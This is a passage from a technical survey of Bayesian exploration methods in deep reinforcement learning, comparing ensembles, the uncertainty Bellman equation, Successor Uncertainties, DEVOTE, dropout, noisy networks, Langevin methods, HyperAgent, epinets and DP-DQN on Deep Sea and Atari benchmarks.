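Training can change only μ and σ. The first term is smallest at μ = μ_Y and the second at σ = 0, so the best fit has the correct mean but zero variance, however large σ_Y is. The agent therefore becomes certain about the value at s₁ while it is still uncertain about the same value at s₂.

This happens because X and Y are independent. If they have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is σ² + σ_Y² − 2ρσσ_Y, which is smallest at σ = ρσ_Y, so perfect correlation preserves all the uncertainty. The failure occurs even without a neural network or decisions, and even when the agent's belief about s₂ is exactly right. Osband and colleagues found this loss of uncertainty in most of the methods that applied variational inference to reinforcement learning. Variational inference approximates the posterior by fitting a simple distribution.

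### Separate targets for separate members

An ensemble can achieve perfect correlation by training each member on its own estimate of the next state's value. Suppose five members value the next state at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, the step to that state gives no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Member's value of the next state | Value learned from its own target | Value learned from the shared average |
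|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 4.5 |

The standard deviation falls only from 2 to 1.8 with separate targets, because of the discount, but it falls to zero with the shared target. If another action is known to be worth 5, an agent with separate targets takes the uncertain step in two episodes out of five. An agent with the shared target never takes it, so it never finds out whether the high estimates were correct.

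Sharing targets across an ensemble can also mislead an agent that uses uncertainty to be cautious. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) studies offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't test its estimates. Many such agents train every ensemble member on the same pessimistic target, such as the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation.

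An analysis of very wide networks shows that training an ensemble on shared targets can make the final value estimate optimistic. With shared targets, the agent calculates a standard deviation at each state, then passes it back through weights that describe how the network generalises from one state to another. Some of these weights can be negative, which turns a penalty into a bonus. With separate targets, the agent passes back each member's deviation and calculates the standard deviation at the end, so the penalty can't change sign. In 1,000 simulations with linear models and random data, shared targets produced an optimistic bonus 221 times.

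### The uncertainty Bellman equation

An ensemble passes back whole value functions. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, instead pass back a single number, an upper bound on the posterior variance of each Q-value. With discounting, their equation is

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) u(s′, a′)

Here π is the policy, P̄ is the posterior mean of the transition probabilities, and the sum runs over next states and actions. The discount is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². The local uncertainty ν covers what the agent doesn't know about this one step:

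ν(s, a) = Var(mean reward) + Q_max² Σ Var(P(s′ | s, a)) / P̄(s′ | s, a)

Q_max is the largest absolute value a Q-value can have. In the tabular case, ν is at most a constant divided by the number of visits.

O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that, for undiscounted episodes of fixed length, u is never smaller than the true posterior variance of the policy's Q-values. They assume that mean rewards lie in a known range and that the agent never revisits a state within an episode. The second assumption makes the transition probabilities at one step independent of the values at later steps. The bound holds trivially after the last step, where all values are zero, and they extend it backward one step at a time.

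Adding variances avoids a fault in ordinary exploration bonuses, which add standard deviations. Suppose one action gives a single reward with variance 1, and another leads through ten rewards with variance 0.1 each. After 25 tries of each action, both value estimates have a variance of 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2, and the uncertainty Bellman equation gives both actions this variance. A bonus equal to the standard deviation of each reward estimate adds up to 0.63 along the chain, so the agent would have to try the chain ten times as often as the single reward for the two bonuses to match. In a simulation where the single reward was better, the agent with the bonus took much longer to discover that.

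The bound can be loose when transitions are random. Suppose a step leads with probability p to a state worth V, and otherwise to a state worth 0. Under the agent's posterior, p is 0.6 or 0.7 and V is 40 or 50, with all four combinations equally likely. The step's value is then 24, 28, 30 or 35, which has a variance of 15.7. Even with Q_max set as low as 50, O'Donoghue and colleagues' formula gives 43.7. Zhou and colleagues' tighter 2020 version gives 21.3, which is still too high because it multiplies the variance of V by the average of p rather than the average of p².

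In *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) derive a local term that makes the equation exact under essentially the same assumptions. They report the figures 21.3 and 15.7 for a small example. Their term subtracts the average randomness of the next state's value and can be negative. The gap closes when both the environment and the policy are deterministic. In their experiments, the sharper estimate helped optimistic agents learn from less data.

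For Atari, O'Donoghue and colleagues gave DQN a second output that learns u by temporal-difference learning, with local uncertainty calculated from the network's last-layer features. This slowed DQN by only about 10%. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + β ζ √u(s, a)

where ζ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for each action and β sets the amount of exploration. After 200 million frames, the median score over 57 games was 95% of the human level, compared with 79% for DQN with epsilon-greedy and 77% for DQN with an exploration bonus. Passing uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time raised the median to 126%. These agents violate most of the theorem's assumptions, and O'Donoghue and colleagues call the method a heuristic.

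### Successor uncertainties

*Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron and colleagues, 2018) shows that accurate variances are not enough for posterior sampling. Suppose an agent must choose "continue" ten times in a row to reach an unknown reward w, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, and stopping early gives nothing. For a policy that always continues, the value of continuing is w at the last decision, 0.9w at the one before, and so on. An agent that draws one value of w for each episode continues all the way in half of its episodes, while one that draws each Q-value independently, with the same variances, does so in only one episode in 1,024.

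Janz and colleagues prove in general that if the sampled Q-values are independent and, in each state, symmetric around the same value for all actions, the agent follows any given sequence of L actions with probability at most 2^−L, which is no better than random play. This holds whatever the variances are, even if the agent keeps the same draws for a whole episode, because the draws for different states are still independent. Sampling from the uncertainty Bellman equation has this flaw.

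They also prove that posterior sampling doesn't need correct variances. Adding the same random number to every Q-value in a state changes all the variances but not the action the agent takes. The agent's behaviour depends only on how often each policy is the best one under the sampled Q-values. The criticism doesn't apply to optimistic agents, which use the mean and variance directly instead of sampling.

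Their own method, also called Successor Uncertainties, keeps the Q-values correlated. It describes each state and action by features φ(s, a), chosen so that the expected reward is the weighted sum φ(s, a)·w. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the discounted sum of the features the agent can expect to meet from then on, so Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w. The agent learns ψ by temporal-difference learning and fits w to the observed rewards by Bayesian linear regression, which gives w a normal posterior with mean μ_w and covariance Σ_w. All the Q-values together then have the distribution

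Q ~ N(Ψμ_w, ΨΣ_wΨᵀ)

where each row of Ψ is the ψ of one state and action. One draw of w sets every Q-value at once. If it makes a distant reward look high, it also raises the value of every action on the way there.

When the features are known and ψ is accurate, the method reproduces both the variances and the behaviour of posterior sampling under the belief that rewards are uncertain but transition probabilities equal the observed frequencies. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can understate the agent's uncertainty. The method also calculates values for a single reference policy, the average of the policies that earlier samples favoured.

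In a test that required an unbroken run of correct moves, the uncertainty Bellman equation did no better than random play. Successor Uncertainties and Bootstrapped DQN both solved large versions, but Bootstrapped DQN needed about 25 times as much computation. The correct action varied at random from state to state. This variation was essential because when the same action is correct everywhere, a method with independent samples can succeed by drawing a general preference for that action, even if it can't explore deeply.

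The Atari results are less clear. Over 49 games, Successor Uncertainties reached a median of 209% of the human score, compared with 160% for Bootstrapped DQN without prior functions and 107% for the uncertainty Bellman equation. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, Successor Uncertainties scored zero, while the uncertainty Bellman equation scored 499. Successor Uncertainties also had a median of zero in Sasso and colleagues' much shorter Atari comparison.

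### Measuring uncertainty with a random value function

A fixed random network can also reveal value uncertainty if the agent learns it in the right way. Zanger and colleagues take a random network g and invent a reward for each transition:

g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′)

Adding up these rewards along a path cancels everything except the first term, so the correct value function for them is g itself. A second network, u, learns this value function by temporal-difference learning. Wherever it has learned successfully,

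u(s, a) − g(s, a) = γ [u(s′, a′) − g(s′, a′)]

An error of 1 at an untried action appears as 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 two steps earlier. Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, the squared error is equivalent to the variance of an ensemble of value networks.

*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) uses the same invented reward for several random networks and adds the largest error to the Q-value when choosing an action. It uses this reward because the errors of networks trained only to copy random outputs, as in random network distillation, can vanish before the agent knows what lies beyond a state. Using those errors as rewards carries them back to earlier states, but only after the agent has visited the unfamiliar state. The paper's agent did better than Bootstrapped DQN and random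 network distillation on several standard exploration tasks. Both methods measure how uncertain a value is without supplying a sample to act on.

### DEVOTE

In September 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues published DEVOTE, an agent that learns a value function together with its uncertainty. They designed it after identifying three ways earlier agents of this kind fail.

**Uncertainty collapses between data points.** The usual random ReLU priors were too close to straight lines to keep ensemble members apart in the gaps. DEVOTE instead uses random Fourier priors, each a sum of many cosine waves:

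g(x) = √(2/m) Σ cos(ω_i · x + b_i)

Here m is the number of waves, the shifts b_i are random, and the frequencies ω_i come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the function varies. The function's values at two points a distance ℓ apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at 2ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ.

On eight standard regression datasets, Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured how often an unfamiliar, badly predicted input received a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. This happened 84% of the time with the best Fourier priors, 75% with ReLU priors and 73% with a bootstrapped ensemble. The bootstrapped ensemble's uncertainty correlated more strongly with the size of the errors, at 0.30 against 0.18 for both kinds of prior. Fourier priors are therefore better for finding unfamiliar states than for estimating how wrong a prediction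 is.

When an agent adds a fixed prior g to a trained network f, the prior adds noise to f's training target, because temporal-difference learning trains f on the reward r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a). If the prior is 3 in one state and −2 in the next, and γ = 0.9, f is trained on a reward of −4.8 for a step with no actual reward. DEVOTE avoids this with temporal uncertainty difference (TUD) learning, which splits f into three networks. The index z selects one of eight prior functions.

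| Network | Target | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Base, b(s, a) | r + γb(s′, a′) | The task's value, without any prior |
| Corrector, c(s, a, z) | −g(s, a, z) | To cancel the prior in visited states |
| Residual, h(s, a, z) | γ(g + c + h)(s′, a′, z) | How much uncancelled prior lies ahead |

The full Q-value is b + g + c + h. Once the residual network has converged, g + c + h equals the expected discounted sum of g + c along the path ahead. This sum is near zero if everything ahead is familiar to the agent. With DEVOTE's discount of 0.998, an uncancelled prior of 1 still adds 0.37 to the sum from 500 steps away. In tests with a fixed policy on a simulated pole and a running robot, the uncertainties from TUD learning usually separated familiar from unfamiliar states better, while the ordinary method overestimated values. On the robot, the uncertainties improved only when ℓ was at least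 2.5.

DEVOTE also replaces g + c in the residual network's target with its absolute value. This keeps positive and negative residuals from cancelling, but the result is no longer a distribution over value functions. It also accumulates uncertainty in much the way O'Donoghue and colleagues warned against. A hundred residuals of +1 or −1 with random signs typically have a sum of magnitude about 10, whereas their absolute values sum to 100. Diaz-Bone and colleagues justify the change empirically, since it made exploration more stable and effective.

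**Networks lose the ability to adapt.** Each time the agent explores a region, the corrector cancels the prior there and the best place to explore changes. Networks that train for a long time on changing targets can stop adapting to them, which is called loss of plasticity. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, a growing share of the exploration policy's neurons became nearly inactive, and the agent stayed in the part of the maze it had already explored.

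DEVOTE counters this with soft resets. Every 250,000 steps, it moves the weights of the residual network and the exploration policy halfway towards new random values, but does not reset the base network. Stronger resets led the agent to cover more of the U-shaped maze. A moderate reset removed nearly all the inactive neurons, but the agent still explored too little, so inactive neurons are not the only cause.

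DEVOTE trains one policy to maximise the base value and another to explore, and it gathers all its data with the exploration policy. That policy maximises

b(s, a) + β × average over z of [ h(s, a, z) + |g(s, a, z) + c(s, a, z)| ]

with β = 1 and b rescaled so that the two parts are comparable. The agent thus acts on an optimistic value, averaged over all the priors. It never draws one value function and follows it, so DEVOTE is not a posterior-sampling agent.

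Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared it with four baselines, using five runs per task. All were built on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control that explores through randomness in its policy. The baselines were SAC alone, SAC with random network distillation, Thompson sampling with an ensemble and random ReLU priors, and SOMBRL, which rewards uncertainty in a learned model of the environment.

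| Task | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea, 50 × 50, no reward | 500,000 | DEVOTE matched the best baseline |
| Spiral maze, no reward | 5 million | DEVOTE covered most; Thompson sampling also did well |
| Running robot, no reward | 5 million | DEVOTE covered most |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 40 million | DEVOTE scored highest; random network distillation was the only baseline to solve it |
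| Robot arm placing a cube | 40 million | DEVOTE scored highest |

In the last two tasks, the reward first helps the agent learn a useful skill and then leaves the agent stuck. For example, the four-legged robot gets a reward for moving towards its goal, but a wall blocks the direct route, and taking the detour reduces its reward.

The Thompson sampling agent that did poorly in Deep Sea and with the running robot had none of DEVOTE's three remedies, so its results don't show that optimism is better than sampling. A fairer test would use a Thompson sampling agent that keeps the signed residuals, which preserve the differences between value functions, and follows one value of z for a whole episode. The published comparisons don't include such an agent.

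Removing DEVOTE's components one at a time showed that their importance depends on the task. TUD learning helped in all three tasks without rewards. Soft resets mattered most in the spiral maze, where the unexplored region keeps moving, while the Fourier prior and the method of carrying uncertainty back to earlier steps mattered more for the running robot. In Deep Sea, the choice of prior mattered little because each cell has its own input code, so almost any random function can distinguish the cells.

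Diaz-Bone and colleagues also had to tune the length scale for each task, using a preliminary comparison of exploration performance. The best value was 1 in the spiral maze and 7.5 for the running robot. They offer no theoretical guarantees, and they tested DEVOTE only on compact state descriptions such as positions and speeds. Fourier priors rely on nearby inputs representing similar states, which may not hold for images or learned features.

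## Replacing the ensemble with a cheaper posterior

An ensemble agent stores and trains all its members, although it acts on only one in each episode. A single network can replace the ensemble if a random input selects which value function it computes. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives such designs a common form, f(x, z), where x is the ordinary input and z, the epistemic index, is a random input drawn from a fixed distribution. Each z gives one plausible function, and the variation across z represents epistemic uncertainty. In an ensemble, z is the number of a member.

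To explore deeply, the agent draws z at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) builds this rule into an agent called ENN-DQN, which works with many kinds of network. Holding z fixed is easy, but it is harder to make the spread of predictions across z shrink in states the agent knows while staying wide in states it has never seen.

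### Dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training, usually to prevent overfitting. If dropout stays on when the agent acts, the network's outputs are random, and z is the list of units that are off. An influential line of work interprets these outputs as approximate posterior samples. Dropout adds no memory and very little computation, and an agent can keep one sample for a whole episode by keeping the same units off.

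The simple objection to using dropout as a posterior is that, with a fixed dropout rate, the spread of the outputs does not depend on how much data the network has seen. Suppose training finds the weights that minimise the average loss, and we then copy every observation a thousand times. The average loss is still the same function of the weights, so the same weights minimise it, and each unit is still dropped with the same probability. The distribution of the outputs is therefore unchanged, whereas a thousand times as much data should make a posterior about 32 times narrower.

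A network with one weight w shows what the distribution looks like. Let the weight be active with probability q, and divide the output by q so that its average is w. If the observed rewards average ȳ, the expected loss is

(w − ȳ)² + w²(1 − q)/q + constant

This is smallest at w = qȳ, where the output is ȳ with probability q and 0 otherwise. With q = 0.5 and an average reward of 4, the network outputs 0 half the time and 4 half the time, whether it has seen one observation or a thousand. If every reward so far has been zero, it always outputs zero, so an agent in Deep Sea has no reason to explore. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) cites Osband's argument that dropout approximates aleatoric risk, not epistemic uncertainty.

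The usual penalty on large weights makes the problem slightly worse. With a penalty of w²/n for n observations, the standard deviation of the output in this example rises from 1.33 after one observation to 2.00 after a thousand.

The designer could also have the dropout rate learned during training, by adding a term to the loss that favours a prior rate and giving it a weight of 1/n. The data then gradually outweigh the prior, and the spread shrinks as it should. Without this term, the lowest achievable loss is ȳ²(1 − q) plus a constant, which favours no dropout even after a single observation.

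This answers the objection about repeated data, but the dropout rate is still learned for each unit or layer rather than for each state. If the agent collects a million transitions in one corner of the environment, the rate falls, which also reduces the spread of predictions in states it has never visited. In the example with no rewards, the network outputs zero whatever the dropout rate.

In the ENN-DQN experiments, dropout did not consistently solve large Deep Sea grids. Sumit Vashishtha's *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* also tested dropout on points arranged in a ring. Dropout's predictions disagreed 2.2 times as much in the empty centre as on the ring, while the ratio for an ensemble with prior functions was 3.8.

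### Noisy networks

Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, add noise to the weights and let training set its size. A noisy layer with input x computes

y = (μ_w + σ_w ⊙ ε_w)x + μ_b + σ_b ⊙ ε_b

Here μ_w and μ_b are the average weights and biases, σ_w and σ_b are the learned noise scales, ε_w and ε_b are random draws, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The draws serve as z. Each noisy layer has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one, but Fortunato and colleagues report little computational overhead.

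They also report that the same agents scored substantially higher on many Atari games than with their usual exploration methods. But common implementations do not keep the same sample for a whole episode. The agent in *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018), for example, draws new noise after every update, which can interrupt a plan many times before the agent completes it.

Holding the noise fixed would not be enough, because the noise scales do not measure epistemic uncertainty. For a single output μ + σε and a target y, the expected squared error is (μ − y)² + σ², so training pushes σ towards zero whatever the data are. With a learning rate of 0.01, σ halves about every 34 updates, even if all the updates use the same observation. Independent targets cause the same failure in temporal-difference learning.

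*Langevin DQN* (Dwaracherla and Van Roy, 2020) cites earlier evidence that noisy networks do not achieve deep exploration. *More Efficient Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Sampling* (Ishfaq, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy networks' returns dropped sharply as a chain task grew longer. Their gains on Atari may come simply from replacing a fixed exploration schedule with noise that training can reduce.

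### A Bayesian last layer

PSDRL samples the last layer of an environment model by Bayesian linear regression. The Bayesian deep Q-network, or BDQN, applies the same method to Q-values. It treats the output of the earlier layers as features φ(s) and gives each action a its own weights w_a, so that Q(s, a) = w_a · φ(s). The weights have a normal posterior with covariance Σ_a, so the variance of the Q-value is

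φ(s)ᵀ Σ_a φ(s)

The agent can draw one set of weights at the start of each episode and use it throughout. The same weights apply in every state, so the sampled Q-values are correlated across states. With the 512 features of an Atari DQN, each action needs a matrix of about 262,000 numbers, which the agent must repeatedly update and factorise. On a small Deep Sea network, Vashishtha measured 0.65 milliseconds per step for BDQN, 1.7 times as long as DQN.

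This posterior does depend on the number of observations but, like PSDRL's, treats the features as known. Suppose the prior covariance is the identity matrix and an unvisited state has features (1, 1), so its value has a variance of 2. If training on unrewarded transitions shrinks those features to (0.1, 0.1), the variance falls to 0.02 even though the agent has learned nothing about the state. The stored matrix also becomes outdated as the features change.

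Vashishtha found that BDQN never solved Deep Sea at N = 20 in ten runs of 10,000 episodes. In the "wheel" bandit, where large rewards are available only in rare situations, regression on learned features had a regret of 9,592, compared with 6,895 for epsilon-greedy. A competitor ran these tests, and the Deep Sea network had only 20 features. Successor Uncertainties did solve large exploration tasks with last-layer regression, but it regresses rewards on features that already describe the rest of the path.

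### Langevin methods

Langevin methods have no index. The sample is the network's current weights, which the agent keeps moving by adding noise to every gradient step. Dwaracherla and Van Roy use the update

θ ← θ − α∇[ L(θ)/B + ψ(θ)/n ] + √(2α/n) z

where θ stands for all the weights, α is the learning rate, and L is the temporal-difference loss summed over a batch of B transitions and divided by twice the noise variance. The buffer holds n transitions, ψ is the negative logarithm of the prior density, and z is fresh standard normal noise for every weight. Without the noise term, this is essentially DQN's update with a penalty on the weights.

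The noise has to shrink with n to match the posterior. Take one unknown number θ, a flat prior, and n observations with mean ȳ and noise variance v. If every update uses all the data, the rule becomes

θ − ȳ ← (1 − α/v)(θ − ȳ) + √(2α/n) z

Each step multiplies the variance of θ by (1 − α/v)² and then adds 2α/n. The variance stops changing when these two effects balance, at

(v/n) / (1 − α/(2v))

For a small learning rate this is almost exactly v/n, the posterior variance. With v = 1 and α = 0.1 it is about 5% too large. In a network with many weights, the data pull the weights back strongly in the directions the data determine and barely at all in others, so the weights wander further where the agent knows less.

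In practice, random batches also add noise. With v = 1, α = 0.001, batches of 32 and a million stored transitions, the choice of batch adds about 15 times as much variance per update as the deliberate noise. With only 10,000 stored transitions, the deliberate noise adds about six times as much variance as the choice of batch.

The weights also move slowly where there are no data. Only the prior pulls back a weight that the data don't determine, and with a prior variance of 1 it does so by a fraction α/n per update. A fresh draw then takes on the order of n/α updates, which is 10 million for α = 0.001 and n = 10,000. Consecutive episodes may therefore use almost the same hypothesis in the regions that matter most for exploration. Dwaracherla and Van Roy rescale the steps with a version of the Adam optimiser, which can change how fast the weights move.

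Langevin DQN updates its weights between episodes and acts greedily on them during the next one. Dwaracherla and Van Roy report that it achieves deep exploration in Deep Sea with one network and no epsilon-greedy actions. Their test is lenient. An agent passes once its average regret falls below 0.8 per episode, which requires success in about one episode in five. They also propose an ensemble version that needs less computation and can include prior functions.

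Ishfaq and colleagues improve the sampler by giving the weights momentum, which helps them move through the posterior faster, and by adding a "feel-good" term that favours weights that assign a high value to the starting state. In environments where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, their theory requires the number of sampling steps to grow with the cube of the number of episodes for the plain sampler and with the square for the momentum version. The deep agents take far fewer steps, four at a time on chains and one at a time on Atari.

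On chains of 25 to 100 states, the agent with both additions stayed close to the best possible return, while Bootstrapped DQN and the other baselines declined sharply. But this chain is an easier test than Deep Sea because "right" is the correct action in every state.

These agents matched or beat the baselines on eight Atari games after 50 million frames, with the clearest advantages in Gravitar and Venture. Ishfaq and colleagues also found that performance collapsed when momentum damping was set very high or very low.

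### Hypermodels and HyperAgent

A hypermodel turns a random index into the weights of another network. In the simplest case, the index ξ is a vector of standard normal numbers, and the output for features x is

f(x, ξ) = x · (μ + Aξ)

Training adjusts μ and the matrix A. The sampled weights have mean μ and covariance AAᵀ, so A can represent any normal posterior if ξ has enough entries. An ensemble is again a special case, where ξ picks out one column of A.

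Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling*, use a hypermodel for only the last layer of a Double DQN and add a fixed random prior. Their agent, HyperAgent, learns A by ordinary gradient descent and never has to compute a covariance matrix. When it stores a transition, it attaches a random vector z of length one. The target for index ξ is then

r + σ ξ·z + γ max f(s′, a′, ξ′)

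where ξ′ is the index used at the next state and σ sets the amount of noise. A transition thus carries different noise for different indices but always the same noise for a given index, as it would for the members of an ensemble.

This noise gives HyperAgent the dependence on data that dropout lacks. In a table of states, let the prior variance of one entry be σ₀² and let β = σ²/σ₀². After N visits, the vector that multiplies ξ is

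(βσ₀z₀ + σz₁ + … + σz_N) / (N + β)

where z₀ comes from the prior. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. The variance is therefore about (β²σ₀² + Nσ²)/(N + β)², which simplifies to σ²/(N + β). It falls with the number of visits, as a posterior variance should. Li and colleagues prove that the number of entries needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of states, actions and steps.

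HyperAgent draws a separate index for every state at the start of an episode and keeps them until the end. Independent draws would normally prevent deep exploration, but each target includes the draw at the next state, so in the tabular analysis a high draw at a distant state raises the values of the states that lead there.

On Deep Sea, Li and colleagues tested grids from N = 20 to N = 120 with ten runs per size. Their strict criterion required an average return of 0.99 over 100 evaluations. HyperAgent's learning time grew in proportion to N. No other agent they tested, including ENN-DQN and an ensemble with prior functions, scaled as well within the limit of 10,000 episodes.

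The Atari comparison used 26 games and 2 million steps. Scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results, and are scaled so that human performance is 1.

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Double DQN, published settings | 0.13 |
| Double DQN, HyperAgent's settings | 0.70 |
| HyperAgent | 1.22 |

Slightly more than half of the improvement came from better settings, and the rest came from the hypermodel and how HyperAgent trains and samples it. An ensemble with prior functions scored 0.22 after 1.5 million steps, but a gap between separately tuned agents is weak evidence when settings alone can raise a score by 0.57.

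HyperAgent also did best on seven of eight games that Li and colleagues chose as hard to explore, ahead of Langevin and variational agents. Ishfaq and colleagues used the same eight games, but with 12.5 million steps instead of 2 million, and they list three of the games as having dense rewards. Montezuma's Revenge is not among the eight.

### The epinet

An epinet is a small network that adds uncertainty to an existing one, called the base network. Osband and colleagues define the combined output as

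f(x, z) = μ(x) + σᴸ(φ(x), z) + σᴾ(x, z)

The base network μ gives the ordinary prediction. The epinet's trainable part σᴸ takes the index z and features φ(x) from the base network, usually its last hidden layer. The epinet's fixed part σᴾ is a random prior function. Training treats φ(x) as constant when it adjusts the epinet, so the epinet cannot distort the base network's features.

The trainable part outputs one vector per action and multiplies it by z:

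σᴸ(φ(x), z) = g(φ(x), z) · z

Suppose z has two entries, and the agent draws z = (0.5, −1.2) at the start of an episode. In some state, the base network's estimates are 0.30 for left and 0.20 for right. For right, the prior's vector (0.2, −0.5) contributes 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.70, and the trainable vector (−0.2, 0.1) contributes −0.10 − 0.12 = −0.22. For left, the prior's vector (0, 0.1) contributes −0.12, and the trainable vector (0.1, 0) contributes 0.05.

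| Action | Base network | Trainable part | Fixed prior | Sampled Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
| Right | 0.20 | −0.22 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The agent goes right, although the base network prefers left. It keeps the same z for the rest of the episode. As the agent gathers data on going right, the trainable part learns to cancel the prior for every z. If the base estimate is correct, the trainable vector approaches (−0.2, 0.5), the sampled value approaches 0.20, and the agent stops going right.

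ENN-DQN trains the network at each index z on its own target, r + γ max f(s′, a′, z), which uses the same z as the prediction. These per-index targets replace the separate targets of an ensemble and preserve uncertainty about later steps. Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with suitable noise in the targets, the epinet's samples approach the exact posterior as the dimension of z grows.

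An epinet with a two-dimensional index and 50 hidden units would add about 28,000 trainable weights (less than 2%) and a fixed prior to an Atari DQN with 18 actions, while ten separate heads add more than 14 million weights. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) describes epinets several orders of magnitude smaller than their image-classification base network. The agent can also evaluate many indices with one pass through the base network, which makes the design practical in reward models for language models.

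*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* compared six networks in the same DQN agent: plain DQN, dropout, an ensemble without priors, an ensemble with prior functions, a linear hypermodel and an epinet. Each used a buffer of 10,000 transitions and batches of 128. Only the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions consistently solved large Deep Sea grids. The epinet matched large ensembles across bsuite with a small fraction of their computation. It also had the lowest regret in a bandit with 1,000 options whose rewards came from a random neural network.

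The linear hypermodel's failure there does not contradict HyperAgent's results, because HyperAgent uses a hypermodel only for the last layer and trains it differently. In the bandit version, the epinet's prior acts directly on the input, so unlike BDQN, it can still distinguish two unvisited states after the learned features have become similar. However, Li and colleagues found that ENN-DQN needed 20 times as many parameters as HyperAgent at N = 20 because its epinet takes in the raw state. The main experiments with epinets cover image classification, bandits and bsuite, so it is still unclear how well they work on Atari.

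### DP-DQN

Vashishtha's own agent, DP-DQN, puts the prior on the data. A Dirichlet process is a distribution over probability distributions. Here it describes which transitions the environment might produce, and sampling from its posterior amounts to giving random weights to real transitions and mixing in invented ones. DP-DQN trains one network on such a mixture before each episode:

1. Draw 50 artificial transitions, with random states, actions and next states and with rewards between 0 and 1.
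2. Give them random weights that add up to a total prior weight W, itself random.
3. Take about H/2 gradient steps for an episode of H steps, each on a fresh batch of real transitions plus the same artificial ones.
4. Freeze the network and act greedily on it until the episode ends.

With the usual settings, the average of W is 4/(4 + N), where N measures how much the agent has learned. For each prediction error, DP-DQN increases N by the error's size relative to the recent standard deviation of those errors, up to a maximum of 1. If N were the number of stored transitions, a buffer of 100,000 unrewarded ones would reduce the average of W to 0.00004 and end exploration.

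This rule is a heuristic, and it weakens the claim that the agent samples from a posterior. If the errors are normally distributed around zero and all shrink together, N still rises by about 0.63 per update. The network also starts each episode from its previous weights and takes only ten steps at N = 20, so successive samples are not independent.

DP-DQN solved Deep Sea at N = 20 in 602 episodes on average, compared with 5,210 for the ensemble with prior functions. Its total computation time was 5 seconds, compared with 103 seconds for the ensemble. At N = 50, with a larger network, it needed 1,925 episodes. It stores as many weights as DQN and needs about 1.8 times as much training computation per episode.

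Much of this advantage probably comes from optimism. The artificial rewards average 0.5, whereas the ensemble's prior functions average about zero. When Vashishtha used artificial rewards averaging zero instead, DP-DQN never found the treasure at N = 20. Taking the highest of ten such draws restored the optimism, and the agent solved the grid in 612 episodes. DP-DQN also normalised its hidden layer, so the comparison with the ensemble does not isolate the effect of the Dirichlet process.

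Other tests gave mixed results. DP-DQN took 27 episodes to solve a six-state river task that PSRL solved in 7, and it roughly matched Bootstrapped DQN on a simulated car that must build up momentum to climb a hill. On a ten-state chain, its regret was 153, compared with 681 for the ensemble, but the artificial rewards averaged 1 for the correct action and 0 for the other, so the prior revealed the correct action.

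The greatest obstacle to wider use is the difficulty of inventing plausible transitions. In Deep Sea, DP-DQN can pick any of the N² cells at random, but a random array of pixels is not a plausible Atari screen. Vashishtha did not test the method on Atari.

### Comparing the methods

When an ensemble would take too much compute, the epinet and HyperAgent are the alternatives with the best evidence on Deep Sea, and HyperAgent also has Atari results. Both combine a fixed prior with indices that stay the same throughout each episode. However, their designers ran most of the favourable tests, so it is worth testing either one on Deep Sea against a small ensemble with prior functions before relying on it.

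Results in the table that share a letter come from the same set of experiments and can be compared. The letter A marks the ENN-DQN experiments, B marks Vashishtha's, and C marks those of Li and colleagues. Results without a letter come from separate set-ups, with different success criteria or training lengths, and can't be compared with any other result. A dash means that none of these experiments gives a result.

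| Method | Memory | Extra computation | Deep Sea | Atari | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with priors | One trained and one fixed network per member | Grows with the number of members | Solves large grids (A); 5,210 episodes at N = 20 (B) | 0.22 after 1.5 million steps (C) | Cost |
| Dropout | One network | Very little | Not reliable on large grids (A) | – | Spread does not track the data |
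| Noisy networks | Noisy layers double | Little | Reported not to explore deeply | Better than epsilon-greedy on many games | Training removes the noise regardless of data |
| Bayesian last layer (BDQN) | One network plus a matrix per action | Matrix updates; 1.7 times DQN's time per step (B) | Failed all ten runs at N = 20 (B) | – | Ignores uncertainty about the features |
| Langevin methods | One network, plus momentum in some versions | Noise for every weight, sometimes extra steps | Explores deeply on a lenient test | Behind HyperAgent on most of eight games (C); competitive after 50 million frames | Slow to draw a new sample |
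| HyperAgent | One network, a larger last layer and a fixed prior | Several indices per update | Solves up to N = 120 (C) | 1.22 after 2 million steps (C) | Theory assumes fixed features |
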